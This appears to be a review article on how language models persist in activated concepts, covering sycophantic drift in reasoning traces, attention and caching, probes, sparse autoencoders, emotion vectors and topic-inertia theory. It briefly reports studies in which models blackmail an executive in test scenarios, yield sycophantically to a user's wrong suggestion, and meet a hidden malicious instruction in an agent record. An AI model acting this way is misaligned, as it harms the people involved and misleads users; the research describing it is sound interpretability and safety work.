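# Persistence of activated concepts in language model reasoning: do models resist changing direction mid-generation?

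## What does it mean for a language model to persist in an idea?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Once it has taken up a topic, a way of framing a question or a tentative answer, its later output often stays with it. Persistence is the tendency to stay with such an idea even after the reason for it is gone or something in the text has contradicted it. Researchers study persistence by changing the input text and observing how the output changes, and by measuring the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

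*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) tested small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In one conversation, a user mentioned that the 2011 tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village in Japan, then asked which geological events are most common along tectonic plate boundaries and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation". The correct option was earthquakes and volcanoes, and the model's first sentences favoured it. In its fifth sentence, the model mentioned the village and wrote that it was leaning towards the user's option. In the sixth, it acknowledged that earthquakes and volcanoes were "definitely related". In the seventh, it wrote that tsunamis might be more directly linked to plate boundaries, and it ended on the wrong answer.

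Duszenko tracked the swing by computing, after each sentence, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right option and that of the user's option. At sentence five it fell from +5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against it. Sentence six raised the value by 2.4, which made the two options roughly equally likely, and sentence seven lowered it by 0.6. The study kept only questions that the model got right more than half the time when asked plainly ten times, so ignorance doesn't explain the error.

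The example alone can't show whether sentence five kept the model on course. The user's suggestion stayed in the conversation throughout, and it may have kept influencing the output regardless of what the model had already written. Separating the two effects requires some idea of what information is available to a model when it produces its next word.

### What a model has to go on

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, starts from a single sentence and writes 4,500 tokens with only that sentence and its own output as input. A reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model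 writes before its final answer, is generated the same way. Once the model has written that it leans towards tidal waves, those words are input for everything after them, just as the user's question is.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Information stays there unless a later layer removes it, but this persistence is from layer to layer at a single position and does not by itself carry anything to the next token.

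Attention does that. At each position an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the results into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and mixes the values accordingly:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The head applies one more linear step to this mixture and adds the result to the residual stream of the current position. So while writing sentence six, the model could draw directly on the user's hint, its own sentence five, or both. Because the keys and values of earlier positions don't change as the text grows, the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache is far more detailed than the text, since it holds the keys and values that each layer computed from the words in context. But for a given model, the text fully determines the cache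 in an ordinary run.

### The instruments

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a token). A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only for generating hypotheses about causes. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a linear probe can miss structure that a non-linear one recovers, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A probe may also detect only information that is already evident from the text. Duszenko's probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 15 percentage points in one model and lost to it by 9 in another.

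Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers study a model's activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. These auxiliary networks break activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. The parts are called SAE latents, and many correspond to something a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. But a latent that can be named may still be of little use for controlling a model's behaviour. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents found latents that separated sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these steered a model reliably. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also cites evaluations in which latents did not consistently outperform simple linear methods at detection.

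A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which the activations track how strongly the model represents a concept. In activation steering, an experimenter adds this direction to the activations while the model writes. If the output changes to match the concept, the direction can cause that behaviour, but this does not show that the model relies on the direction without steering. Steering too strongly also ruins the text, and the model may recover from the steering.

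A prefill is text that an experimenter places at the start of the model's reply and the model then continues. Experimenters can use it to test directly what a given sentence does, even one the model would rarely write. But the model may not treat that sentence as it treats its own text. *Interrupting the Loop* calls its injected sentences indistinguishable from the model's own text, which is plausible for a base model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a difference in models with assistant training. The entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from elsewhere. A base model showed no such gap.

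*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences expressing attitudes such as doubt or ethical concern into reasoning traces that were heading towards blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces mostly had effects near zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point changed its decisions much more. So when a prefill fails to hold a model to a course, that is only weak evidence that the model's own words would fail too.

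Counterfactual rollouts avoid the problem by letting the model write everything. The experimenter samples many completions of a trace from just before a sentence and many from just after it, then compares the answers. Duszenko used 20 completions on each side and defined a sentence's importance as the share of correct answers without it minus the share with it. If 16 of 20 completions were correct without the sentence and 5 of 20 with it, its importance would be 0.55. With samples this small, the standard error can reach about 0.16, so only large differences are informative. Duszenko set the threshold at 0.5 for a sentence that commits a model to agreeing with the user. Rollouts show that a sentence mattered, but not how. They can also understate its importance, because a model often reintroduces a deleted thought a few sentences later in other words.

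### What persists, and where

The context can activate at least three kinds of thing: a topic, a framing or behaviour, and an answer. These need not change together. In the tectonic plates trace, the topic stayed the same throughout, as it should have, but in sentence five a framing based on the user's family history appeared and the favoured answer changed. A researcher who measured only how similar each sentence's topic was to that of the previous sentence would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

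A framing makes some considerations more prominent than others. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies this by giving models the same pairs of sentences under different instructions, one stressing whether the first sentence supports the second, another stressing whether they conflict. This design can show that a framing is active but not that it persists, because the instruction is still in the prompt when the model answers. To show persistence, a study has to test the model after the reason for the framing no longer applies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with behaviours such as refusing a request. It tests whether a model that refuses in one conversational turn is more likely to refuse in the next, when the user has moved on to a new question.

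An idea may persist through the visible text, so that the words alone are enough to bring its effect back. Macar and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions and a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They took 40 reasoning traces that had ended on the hinted wrong answer without ever mentioning the hint, and cut each trace off after each successive sentence. They then added each partial trace to the same question without the hint and sampled 100 completions. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The text shaped by the hint therefore still influenced the answer after the hint itself was removed. The tectonic plates example lacks this control.

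Persistence may also lie in activations not yet expressed in the text. G. and Lindsey gave models open-ended prompts and found that those with assistant training had largely settled on a topic before producing the first token of the reply. There was no reply yet to be consistent with, so the leaning must have been in what the model had computed from the prompt. Prefilling the reply with a different topic raised the entropy of the output. Visible words also act through the activations they produce, so persistence in text can be distinguished from persistence in activations by checking whether a fresh run, given only the words, shows the same leaning.

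### When staying on course is resistance

Continuity is usually good in a language model's output. If a user asks for an essay on tides, the tenth paragraph should still be about tides. A model resists changing direction when it stays on course more than the evidence in its context warrants, where evidence includes instructions as well as facts. Some experiments change the evidence partway through the context. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses a context with thousands of lines in JSON, a strict data format, followed by an instruction to produce a table in Markdown. JSON is the correct continuation until that instruction appears, so a model shows resistance only if it keeps writing JSON afterward.

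Reasoning traces rarely have such a clean break, because the new considerations come from the model itself. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a statistical test for this situation. Someone who can foresee that further thought will make them surer has reason to be surer already. A rational reasoner's change of belief $\Delta b$ should therefore be unpredictable from the prior belief alone, which is the martingale property:

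$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p$$

The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing the change in belief on the prior belief. The property predicts a slope of zero. A positive slope means models tend to move further towards the side they already favoured. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.04 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.4.

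He and colleagues applied the test to models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A separate judge model read each step and rated the belief it expressed. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with chain-of-thought reasoning. Random error in the judge's ratings can't explain this, since noise in the prior pushes the slope downwards. But the score could also be positive if the judge rated longer arguments as more confident, or if the model understated its confidence in its first guess and then reasoned its way to a well-founded view. In forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which counts against a harmless explanation. He and colleagues did not demonstrate such a link for the paper decisions, so the question remains open there.

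The test also applies only to beliefs the model expresses. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves that an exact outside forecast of whether a trace will end correctly is always a martingale, however strongly the model resists changing direction, because the forecast already accounts for that resistance.

Their experiments provide a counterexample to the tectonic plates case. At 90 points where a small model held the correct answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a sentence announcing an earlier error and giving a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right in only 32.2% of cases and gave the planted answer in 64.4%. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The wrong answer had clearly become active, but it did not persist.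 This result may not generalise, because a model can redo a calculation and discover the mistake, no sympathetic user was pressing for the wrong answer, and the planted sentence was handwritten, which may have made it easier to reject.

### A phenomenon with many names

The literature has no single name for this. *Position* (2026) defines "topic inertia", in what it calls a hypothetical case study, as a model becoming more likely to stay on the input's topic as the input gets longer, which could simply be competence. Simhi and colleagues describe "carryover effects" between turns, He and colleagues write about "belief entrenchment", and *Overcoming State Inertia* uses "state inertia" in its title. The term "hypothesis lock-in" comes from *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which models reasoning as a first guess followed by text conditioned on that guess, so that sentences contradicting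 it become improbable.

Other terms cover cases that may not be persistence. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) defines "cognitive inertia" as resistance to correction despite clear evidence, and divides it into "inertia of motion", or needless rechecking, and "inertia of direction", or reasoning rigidity. Its example of rigidity is a model that reads a puzzle about a single card and assumes the familiar deck of 52. That assumption comes from training, since nothing earlier in the conversation had suggested a full deck. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports "answer pre-commitment" on a question where driving was right and 194 of 210 samples chose walking. A model that starts and ends with the same wrong answer may be holding to it, or may make that mistake however it reasons. *Why Thinking Hurts* (2026) uses "linguistic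 inertia" to mean that a recommendation system gives weight to its written reasoning at the expense of the user's history.

The word "commitment" needs the most care because papers define it differently. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses "premature commitment" for cases where the wrong option takes the lead by the midpoint of a trace and never loses it, which happened in 33.8% of one vision-language model's chain-of-thought errors. Zhou and colleagues define commitment as the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped reasoning at that point, and this probability can collapse and recover within a few sentences. Only the first definition comes close to the ordinary sense of commitment, the point after which the answer no longer changes if the model continues.

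## Where is an activated concept kept between one token and the next?

Recurrent neural networks, a common design for language models before transformers, compute a new state $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ at each step $t$ from the previous state and the current input. Any information they retain from earlier inputs has to be in $s_t$. A transformer has no such state. At each new position, its residual stream starts with little more than the identity of the current token. An earlier concept can reach that position through attention to the keys and values of earlier positions, or through the text itself, because the concept influenced which words the model wrote.

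An attention head in layer 20 reads what the model had computed by layer 20 at earlier positions, and adds its result to the residual stream at layer 20 of the current one. Information from earlier positions can therefore reach the same layer or higher ones, but not lower ones. If a conclusion first forms in layer 40, the first 39 layers at later positions have no access to it unless the model writes it down, in which case it re-enters at the first layer as ordinary text. Each hidden revision of a quantity that depends on the last one has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many such revisions a transformer can make without writing the intermediate results down.

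"Keeping" a concept could mean several things. The concept might be detectable in the activations at every later position. It might be stored in the cache only at the position where the model first computed it, and appear nowhere else until an attention head retrieves it. Or it might not be stored at all, and the model might derive it again from the words whenever it becomes relevant.

### Emotions that come and go

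Emotions make a good test because in people they last. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers recorded the residual stream on these stories and averaged it over all tokens from the fiftieth onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $m_e$ is the mean of these averages over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

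$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

This method should favour a lasting signal if there is one, because averaging over a whole story dilutes anything that appears at only a few tokens. Yet on the original stories, the vectors were most active in the passages that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. Longer transcripts show a similar pattern. In one test, an early snapshot of the model plays a company's email assistant and blackmails an executive. The "desperate" vector stays at its baseline through the introductory emails and jumps at the executive's plea to keep an affair secret. It remains high while the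 model reasons its way to blackmail, then drops when the model answers an email of praise from the chief executive.

The active emotion also changes with the speaker. During the user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's apparent emotion, and during the reply they reflect the assistant's. Activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, predicted the emotions in the next 20 tokens better (r = 0.87) than activations at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party. Both sets work for any pair of characters, and the researchers found no direction reserved for the assistant's emotions.

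The model still retains the emotional context. In one experiment, a user writes that things in their marriage have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, and then describes an upcoming anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the two versions differ at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all during the party sentence. In the late layers, activation of the "happy" vector differs slightly throughout the party sentence and strongly at the colon before the reply. Because the words in the party sentence are the same, attention must have brought the difference forward from the earlier sentence.

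Another 16 prompts described two people with different emotions and then mentioned both again. When the text returned to a calm friend, activation of the calm vector rose in the later layers, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model did not need to keep calm active between mentions because it could retrieve it when the friend came up again.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a preamble assigns an emotion to a character, who then expresses it, hides it or talks about something unrelated. They trained a linear probe to identify the emotion from 15 options while the character was speaking. It was right 71% of the time for expressed emotions, 76% for hidden ones and 39% for unrelated topics, against about 7% by chance. The researchers were right to doubt that this shows a lasting state. On ordinary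 documents, the probe's directions responded very weakly, and the passages that activated them most had little discernible emotional content. The probe may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. It may also have detected what attention fetched from the preamble, which would again be retrieval rather than a lasting state.

The negative result covers only what these probes could detect. A lasting state could exist in a non-linear form, or in keys and values that have no visible effect until an attention head uses them. A fixed probe is also reliable only if a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, which it may not. Still, the best reading of these experiments is that a steady emotional tone comes from the same concept becoming active again at each step, as attention brings in the earlier context that triggers it.

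### Holding a word while writing something else

Instructions can keep an irrelevant concept active, even though it should fade quickly if a model activates concepts when they help it predict the text. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude models were told to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey also asked the model to talk about each word, and derived a direction for the word from the activations just before the model replied. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence pointed in that direction (their cosine similarity).

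When the model was told to think about the word, the similarity was clearly above its level for unrelated words, though it varied widely from token to token. It was lower when the model was told not to think about the word, but still slightly above that level. The basic result held in every model tested, and offering a reward for thinking about the word worked much like a direct instruction. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the models, the similarity returned to baseline by the final layer, so the activated concept had effectively no influence on the output.

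Open-weight models from 270 million to 235 billion parameters show the same gap between the two instructions, with no clear trend by model size. Since even very small models have this capacity, it probably doesn't depend on anything like sophisticated self-control. But the concept doesn't always stay out of the output. When told to think about a word, Gemma 3 27B changed more than a quarter of the sentences it was supposed to copy, usually to work the word in.

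Lindsey speculates that some attention heads may attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, and so bring a trace of any mentioned word to every later position. An instruction to think about the word may then mark certain tokens, through their keys, as worth attending to, so that heads fetch more of it. On this account, the concept stays in the prompt rather than in the copied sentence, and the model retrieves it again at each token.

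Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied silent concepts with a different instrument, the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

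Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, but the researcher does not have to choose the concept beforehand.

Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the list in a range of layers, then gave way to the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the list at the same token went from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven" as the layers progressed. This order suggests that the model redid the calculation at that token, since there would be little reason for "nine" to appear before "seven" if the model had only fetched an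 answer it worked out earlier.

Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the concept reached the top of the list. It almost never did without any instruction, and it often did when they told the model to think about the concept. When they told the model to ignore it (the "don't think" condition), the concept still reached the top sometimes, but less often than when the model was told to think about it. They compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people who try to suppress a thought have it more often than people who received no instruction.

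But an instruction to ignore a concept has to mention it, and in the paper's own tests, merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Compared with a bare mention, the instruction to ignore the concept seems to reduce its activity. Telling the model "don't think about" a word suppressed it less than telling the model to ignore it. In Gemma 3 27B, the "don't think" condition is barely distinguishable from a control prompt that never contains the word. The remaining activity is therefore better evidence that mentioning a concept leaves it partly active than that the model resists the instruction. It is also a weak form of persistence, since in the models where the signal disappears before the final layer, the concept no longer affects the output.

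### Choices that nobody wrote down

In these experiments the prompt named the concept or gave the model what it needed to derive it. A harder case is a choice that the text doesn't determine. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model had done so, they asked whether the number was $i$, with a separate conversation for each $i$ and 200 trials per question. A model that has settled on one number and answers honestly must satisfy

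$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{is it } i?) = 1$$

Eleven of the 17 models had a sum below 0.05 because they answered no to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but it was probably close to the target of 1 by coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 when the range contained three numbers and 0.08 when it contained 20.

Passing this test would be weaker evidence of a remembered choice than it seems. The text before the final question is the same in every trial, so the model computes the same activations from it. Randomness enters only when the software samples a token. A model therefore can't silently pick a number at random and remember it. Any number it settled on during the acknowledgement would be the same in every trial. GPT-4o said yes to seven in 60.5% of trials at the standard sampling setting and in 89.5% at a setting with very little randomness. A fixed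 hidden seven would produce that pattern, but so would a tendency to accept the most popular guess. People asked for a number also favour seven.

Huang and colleagues next had two models silently choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended when the answers no longer fit any object on a list of 60. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, which forces the model to reconcile each answer with all the previous ones.

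The control experiments only partly support this. Naming the object for GPT-4o at every step raised the share of completed games to 21%, and also supplying the correct rankings of all the objects raised it to 27.5%. So the model still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games in which it had nothing to remember. Missing memory makes the game harder, but most of the failures must have some other cause.

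The clearest result comes from a number trick. The model silently chooses four numbers, then follows instructions to duplicate, move and discard them, setting one aside along the way. The steps guarantee that the last remaining number equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, most models got this right in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, in 26%. Among models that reason in writing first, DeepSeek R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145. Some successes are weaker evidence that the model tracked the numbers, because a model that answers seven to both questions also passes, and two thirds of o1-mini's correct answers involved a seven. Still, we would expect written reasoning to help, because information moves upward through the layers. Each rearrangement depends on the result of the one before, and writing the numbers down lets the model start each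 step from the bottom layer again.

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better on particular games. But the point about chance still applies to any ordinary transformer whose only random step is choosing a token.

The results are also compatible with G. and Lindsey's finding that assistant models have largely settled on a topic before writing the first token of a reply. The prompt can determine this leaning, and the model can then recompute it whenever needed. Gurnee and colleagues observed the same thing on a small scale. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was active at the colon just before the answer. This shows that the model had chosen a sport when it had to answer, but not that it had held that choice since the instruction.

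### Slow and fast features

Experiments with instructions show what a model can hold on request. To learn what normally lasts as a model reads, researchers have measured how quickly different parts of its activations change. The usual SAE is poorly suited to this because it analyses each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the SAE training objective implicitly assumes that the concepts at each position are independent of those at every other position, and that the number of active concepts stays roughly constant. Neither assumption fits the measured activations, which took more dimensions to describe as a text went on. A combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could also reproduce up to 80% of the variance at the current token.

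That 80% measures how predictable an activation is, whatever makes it predictable. Documents tend to stay on their subject, so neighbouring tokens would have similar activations even if the model derived the subject afresh from local words. Lubana and colleagues use this predictability for a different decomposition, which splits each activation into a part that their method can predict from earlier activations and a new part at right angles to it. The predictable part changes slowly, and in stories it changes at the boundaries between events.

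Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured duration for individual SAE latents in two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the strength of the activation at token $t$ along the direction of latent $j$. They compared its average strength $\tau$ tokens after the latent was active with its strength at the time:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - E[p_j]}{E[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - E[p_j]}$$

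A value of 1 means that the whole increase remains, and 0 means that the signal has returned to its average. The signal outlasted the token that activated the latent, by very different amounts for different latents. It faded faster in a control text that Luo and colleagues assembled from sentences of unrelated documents, so continuity across sentences matters. But a real document also contains more words on the same subject, which would activate the latent again. The party experiment in Sonnet 4.5 separates persistence from reactivation better, because the later words there were identical.

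To make the durations explicit, Luo and colleagues gave each latent a running memory:

$$M_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{s=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-s} a_s$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at token $t$ and $a_s$ is the latent's activity at token $s$. Older activity counts for less. Training sets a separate $\lambda$ for each latent to best reconstruct the model's activations. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a past contribution halves in about seven tokens; at the maximum of 0.999, it takes nearly 700. An earlier design, the Temporal SAE, fixes in advance which latents should be slow, but signals in its two groups of latents did not clearly differ in how long they lasted.

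Most latents became fast during training. They were active relatively often at nouns and were easy to describe from local examples. The slow ones were more active at punctuation and conjunctions, and their running memory tracked the subject of the text. Luo and colleagues spliced together exam questions from different fields and trained a probe to identify the current field. Choosing the probe's latents by slowness alone worked almost as well as choosing them using the correct labels.

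In another test, Gemma-2-2B read records of an AI agent that had come across a hidden malicious instruction. Probes on fast latents detected the instruction best at the point where it appeared, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while slow latents retained a clearer signal. Part of that retention comes from the autoencoder's running memory, a recurrent variable that Gemma doesn't have. Luo and colleagues suspect that the slow latents also reactivated later, which would reflect information that Gemma itself had carried forward, but the test doesn't separate the two contributions.

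Lasting information may occupy a small part of the activation space. In preliminary measurements on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about 31 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space accounted for roughly 80% of the extra persistence of slow directions over random ones. Shuffling the tokens within each document cut the persistence of the slowest directions from 17 tokens to one, so the persistence depends on word order and not just on which words a document contains. The directions lie unusually close to the ones that attention writes to, as expected if attention maintains them. Most of them seem to track the kind of document the model is reading, including its register, formatting and source, which is closer to a framing than to a line of reasoning.

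Another way to find slow information is to analyse the average activation over a whole conversational turn, as an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B does in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). In one example, the model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a nine in it. An ordinary SAE mostly found latents for digits and arithmetic, while the averaging SAE found a latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaging SAE's latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the average can't show when a concept was active, so a latent that represents a whole turn may correspond to a steady signal or to a strong one at a few tokens.

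### What the cache stores and what the model rebuilds

Cached activations can store a concept that doesn't appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by inserting "lightning" into the activations on a user's message that never mentioned it. The model named lightning only when it came to report what thought it had detected, so the concept had stayed in the cache without affecting the words in between. In an ordinary run, with nothing inserted, though, the model could rebuild the whole cache from the text.

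Topics, framings and emotions persist as a record at earlier token positions. The model recomputes the concept's activity at the current token, either by retrieving that record or by interpreting the words again, and experiments seldom show which. A tentative answer can persist in the same way if the prompt is enough to determine it. An arbitrary choice between equally good options must appear in the text before it can constrain what the model writes next, and so must the result of a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform.

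This arrangement somewhat favors outdated concepts. A recurrent network can overwrite its state when it reads a correction, but a transformer leaves the keys and values of the earlier tokens unchanged and adds new ones after them. The old concept stays available as long as those tokens remain in the context, and the model abandons it only if later computation gives the correction more weight.

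## Why does generated text tend to stay on its topic?

Whether a model leaves a topic depends on how much weight it gives the tokens that introduced the topic relative to later tokens. To study this balance, researchers can use a model small enough that they can prove how its attention behaves. They can also treat the context as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, and compare the model's predictions with those of an ideal reasoner.

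### Counting words in one attention layer

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, analysed a model with a single attention layer that always outputs the highest-scoring token. The ratio between the attention weights of two tokens depends only on those tokens and on the last token of the input. Each occurrence of a token adds its weight to that token's score, so a token $i$ that occurs $k_i$ times with weight $A_i$ scores

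$$\text{score}_i = k_i A_i$$

A token that doesn't occur in the input scores zero, which means the model can only repeat words it has already been given.

The weights come from training, and a token-priority graph describes what the model learns. Each possible last token has its own graph. Suppose a training text about tides contains "moon" and "sea", ends in "sea" and continues with "moon". (The paper uses numbered tokens instead of words.) The graph for "sea" then gets an arrow from "moon" to every other token in that text, because "moon" was the right continuation. If a path leads from "moon" to "sea" and none leads back, "moon" has higher priority and training gives it a larger weight. If paths lead both ways, because other texts ending in "sea" continued differently, the two tokens have equal priority and equal weight.

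Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez define a topic as a complete set of these graphs. The definition covers which word should come next in a given context, but not meaning. They then compare a model trained on one topic, say tides, with a model trained on two, say tides and fishing, and give both an input about tides. The mixed model's graphs contain all the arrows from both topics. The extra arrows can create a path back from "sea" to "moon", which turns a strict order into a tie, but they can't remove the path from "moon" to "sea". Training on fishing as well can therefore weaken the priorities of the tides topic but can't reverse them.

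The prediction can still change, because the score also depends on counts. Take the input "moon sea sea sea" with illustrative weights from the paper:

| Training | Weight of "moon" | Weight of each "sea" | Score of "moon" | Score of "sea" | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tides only | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 | moon |
| Tides and fishing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 × 0.40 = 0.40 | 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 | sea |

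Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez call this a change of topic, because the mixed model departs from what the tides model would predict. They prove that such a change requires a lower-priority token to occur more often than any single top-priority token. A top-priority token has the largest weight in both models. If no other token occurs more often, it also has the largest count, so both models either choose it or tie it with another token. Being more frequent isn't always enough to change the topic. With only two occurrences of "sea", for example, the mixed model would score the two words equally.

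Their result on length assumes that the input is drawn at random, with each top-priority token more likely than any lower-priority one. As the input grows, the counts come to match these probabilities, and the chance that a lower-priority token is ahead falls to zero. In simulations with a vocabulary of ten tokens, the mixed model never changed topic on inputs of four tokens, probably because such short inputs leave little room for a large enough majority. It changed topic on 0.54% of inputs of eight tokens and 1.40% of inputs of sixteen, after which the rate fell to 0.86% at 64 tokens, 0.02% at 256 and zero at 512. More overlap between the topics mostly produced more ties and did not produce more changes.

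A longer input removes the effect of chance on the counts. This favours the topic only because the theorem assumes that the underlying frequencies already do. If a lower-priority word were the most frequent in the long run, a longer input would make the condition for a change of topic almost certain to hold.

The other assumptions limit the result more. Since the model can only repeat tokens from the input, which all belong to the topic, even the "changed" prediction is a word from the topic. The mixed model writes "sea" where an expert on tides would write "moon", but it can't switch to politics. A single layer of this kind also ignores word order, apart from the last token. It would count the phrase "enough about tides" as one more mention of tides, whereas a deep model can combine the words into a request to stop.

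The result also depends on greedy choice, in which the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The scores in the table sum to one, and if the software drew tokens in proportion to them, even the tides model would write "sea" 30% of the time. Oddly, under the definition of change, the mixed model would no longer count as having left the topic if "sea" occurred eight times and the relative weights stayed the same, because the tides model would then also predict "sea".

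The theorems cover only a fixed input, not one that grows during generation. But if the software appends "sea" to the toy sequence and runs the mixed model again, "sea" leads by even more, and the model repeats it forever. This suggests how a majority in the text could sustain itself. *Position*, which bases its hypothetical study of topic inertia on this work, explicitly excludes long outputs and multi-step reasoning.

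Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each model to continue the abstracts of 100 scientific papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, giving it the first 10 to 150 words of each abstract. One version of the prompt included three excerpts from the same paper, and the other also included three from a different paper. The two continuations tended to be more similar when the opening was longer, so the excerpts from the different paper made less difference. When the openings came from 50 of the papers' introductions and ran up to 1,210 words, similarity also generally rose with length, though only marginally for DeepSeek-V3.

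This is weak support for the theorem. The model was instructed to write the rest of that particular abstract, so it was following the instruction when it stayed on topic. A longer opening also narrows down what should come next. Because each excerpt was 800 tokens long, even a prompt with a ten-word opening contained plenty of text about the paper. The experiment shows that irrelevant material has less influence when the task is better specified, which is not the same as persistence.

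### Context as evidence

Most documents keep to a subject. A reader who comes across four sentences about tides will expect a fifth, and a model trained on such documents should too. Bayes' rule gives the strength of this expectation. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the text is about tides, $c'$ the hypothesis that it is about something else, and $x$ the text so far:

$$\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} \times \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

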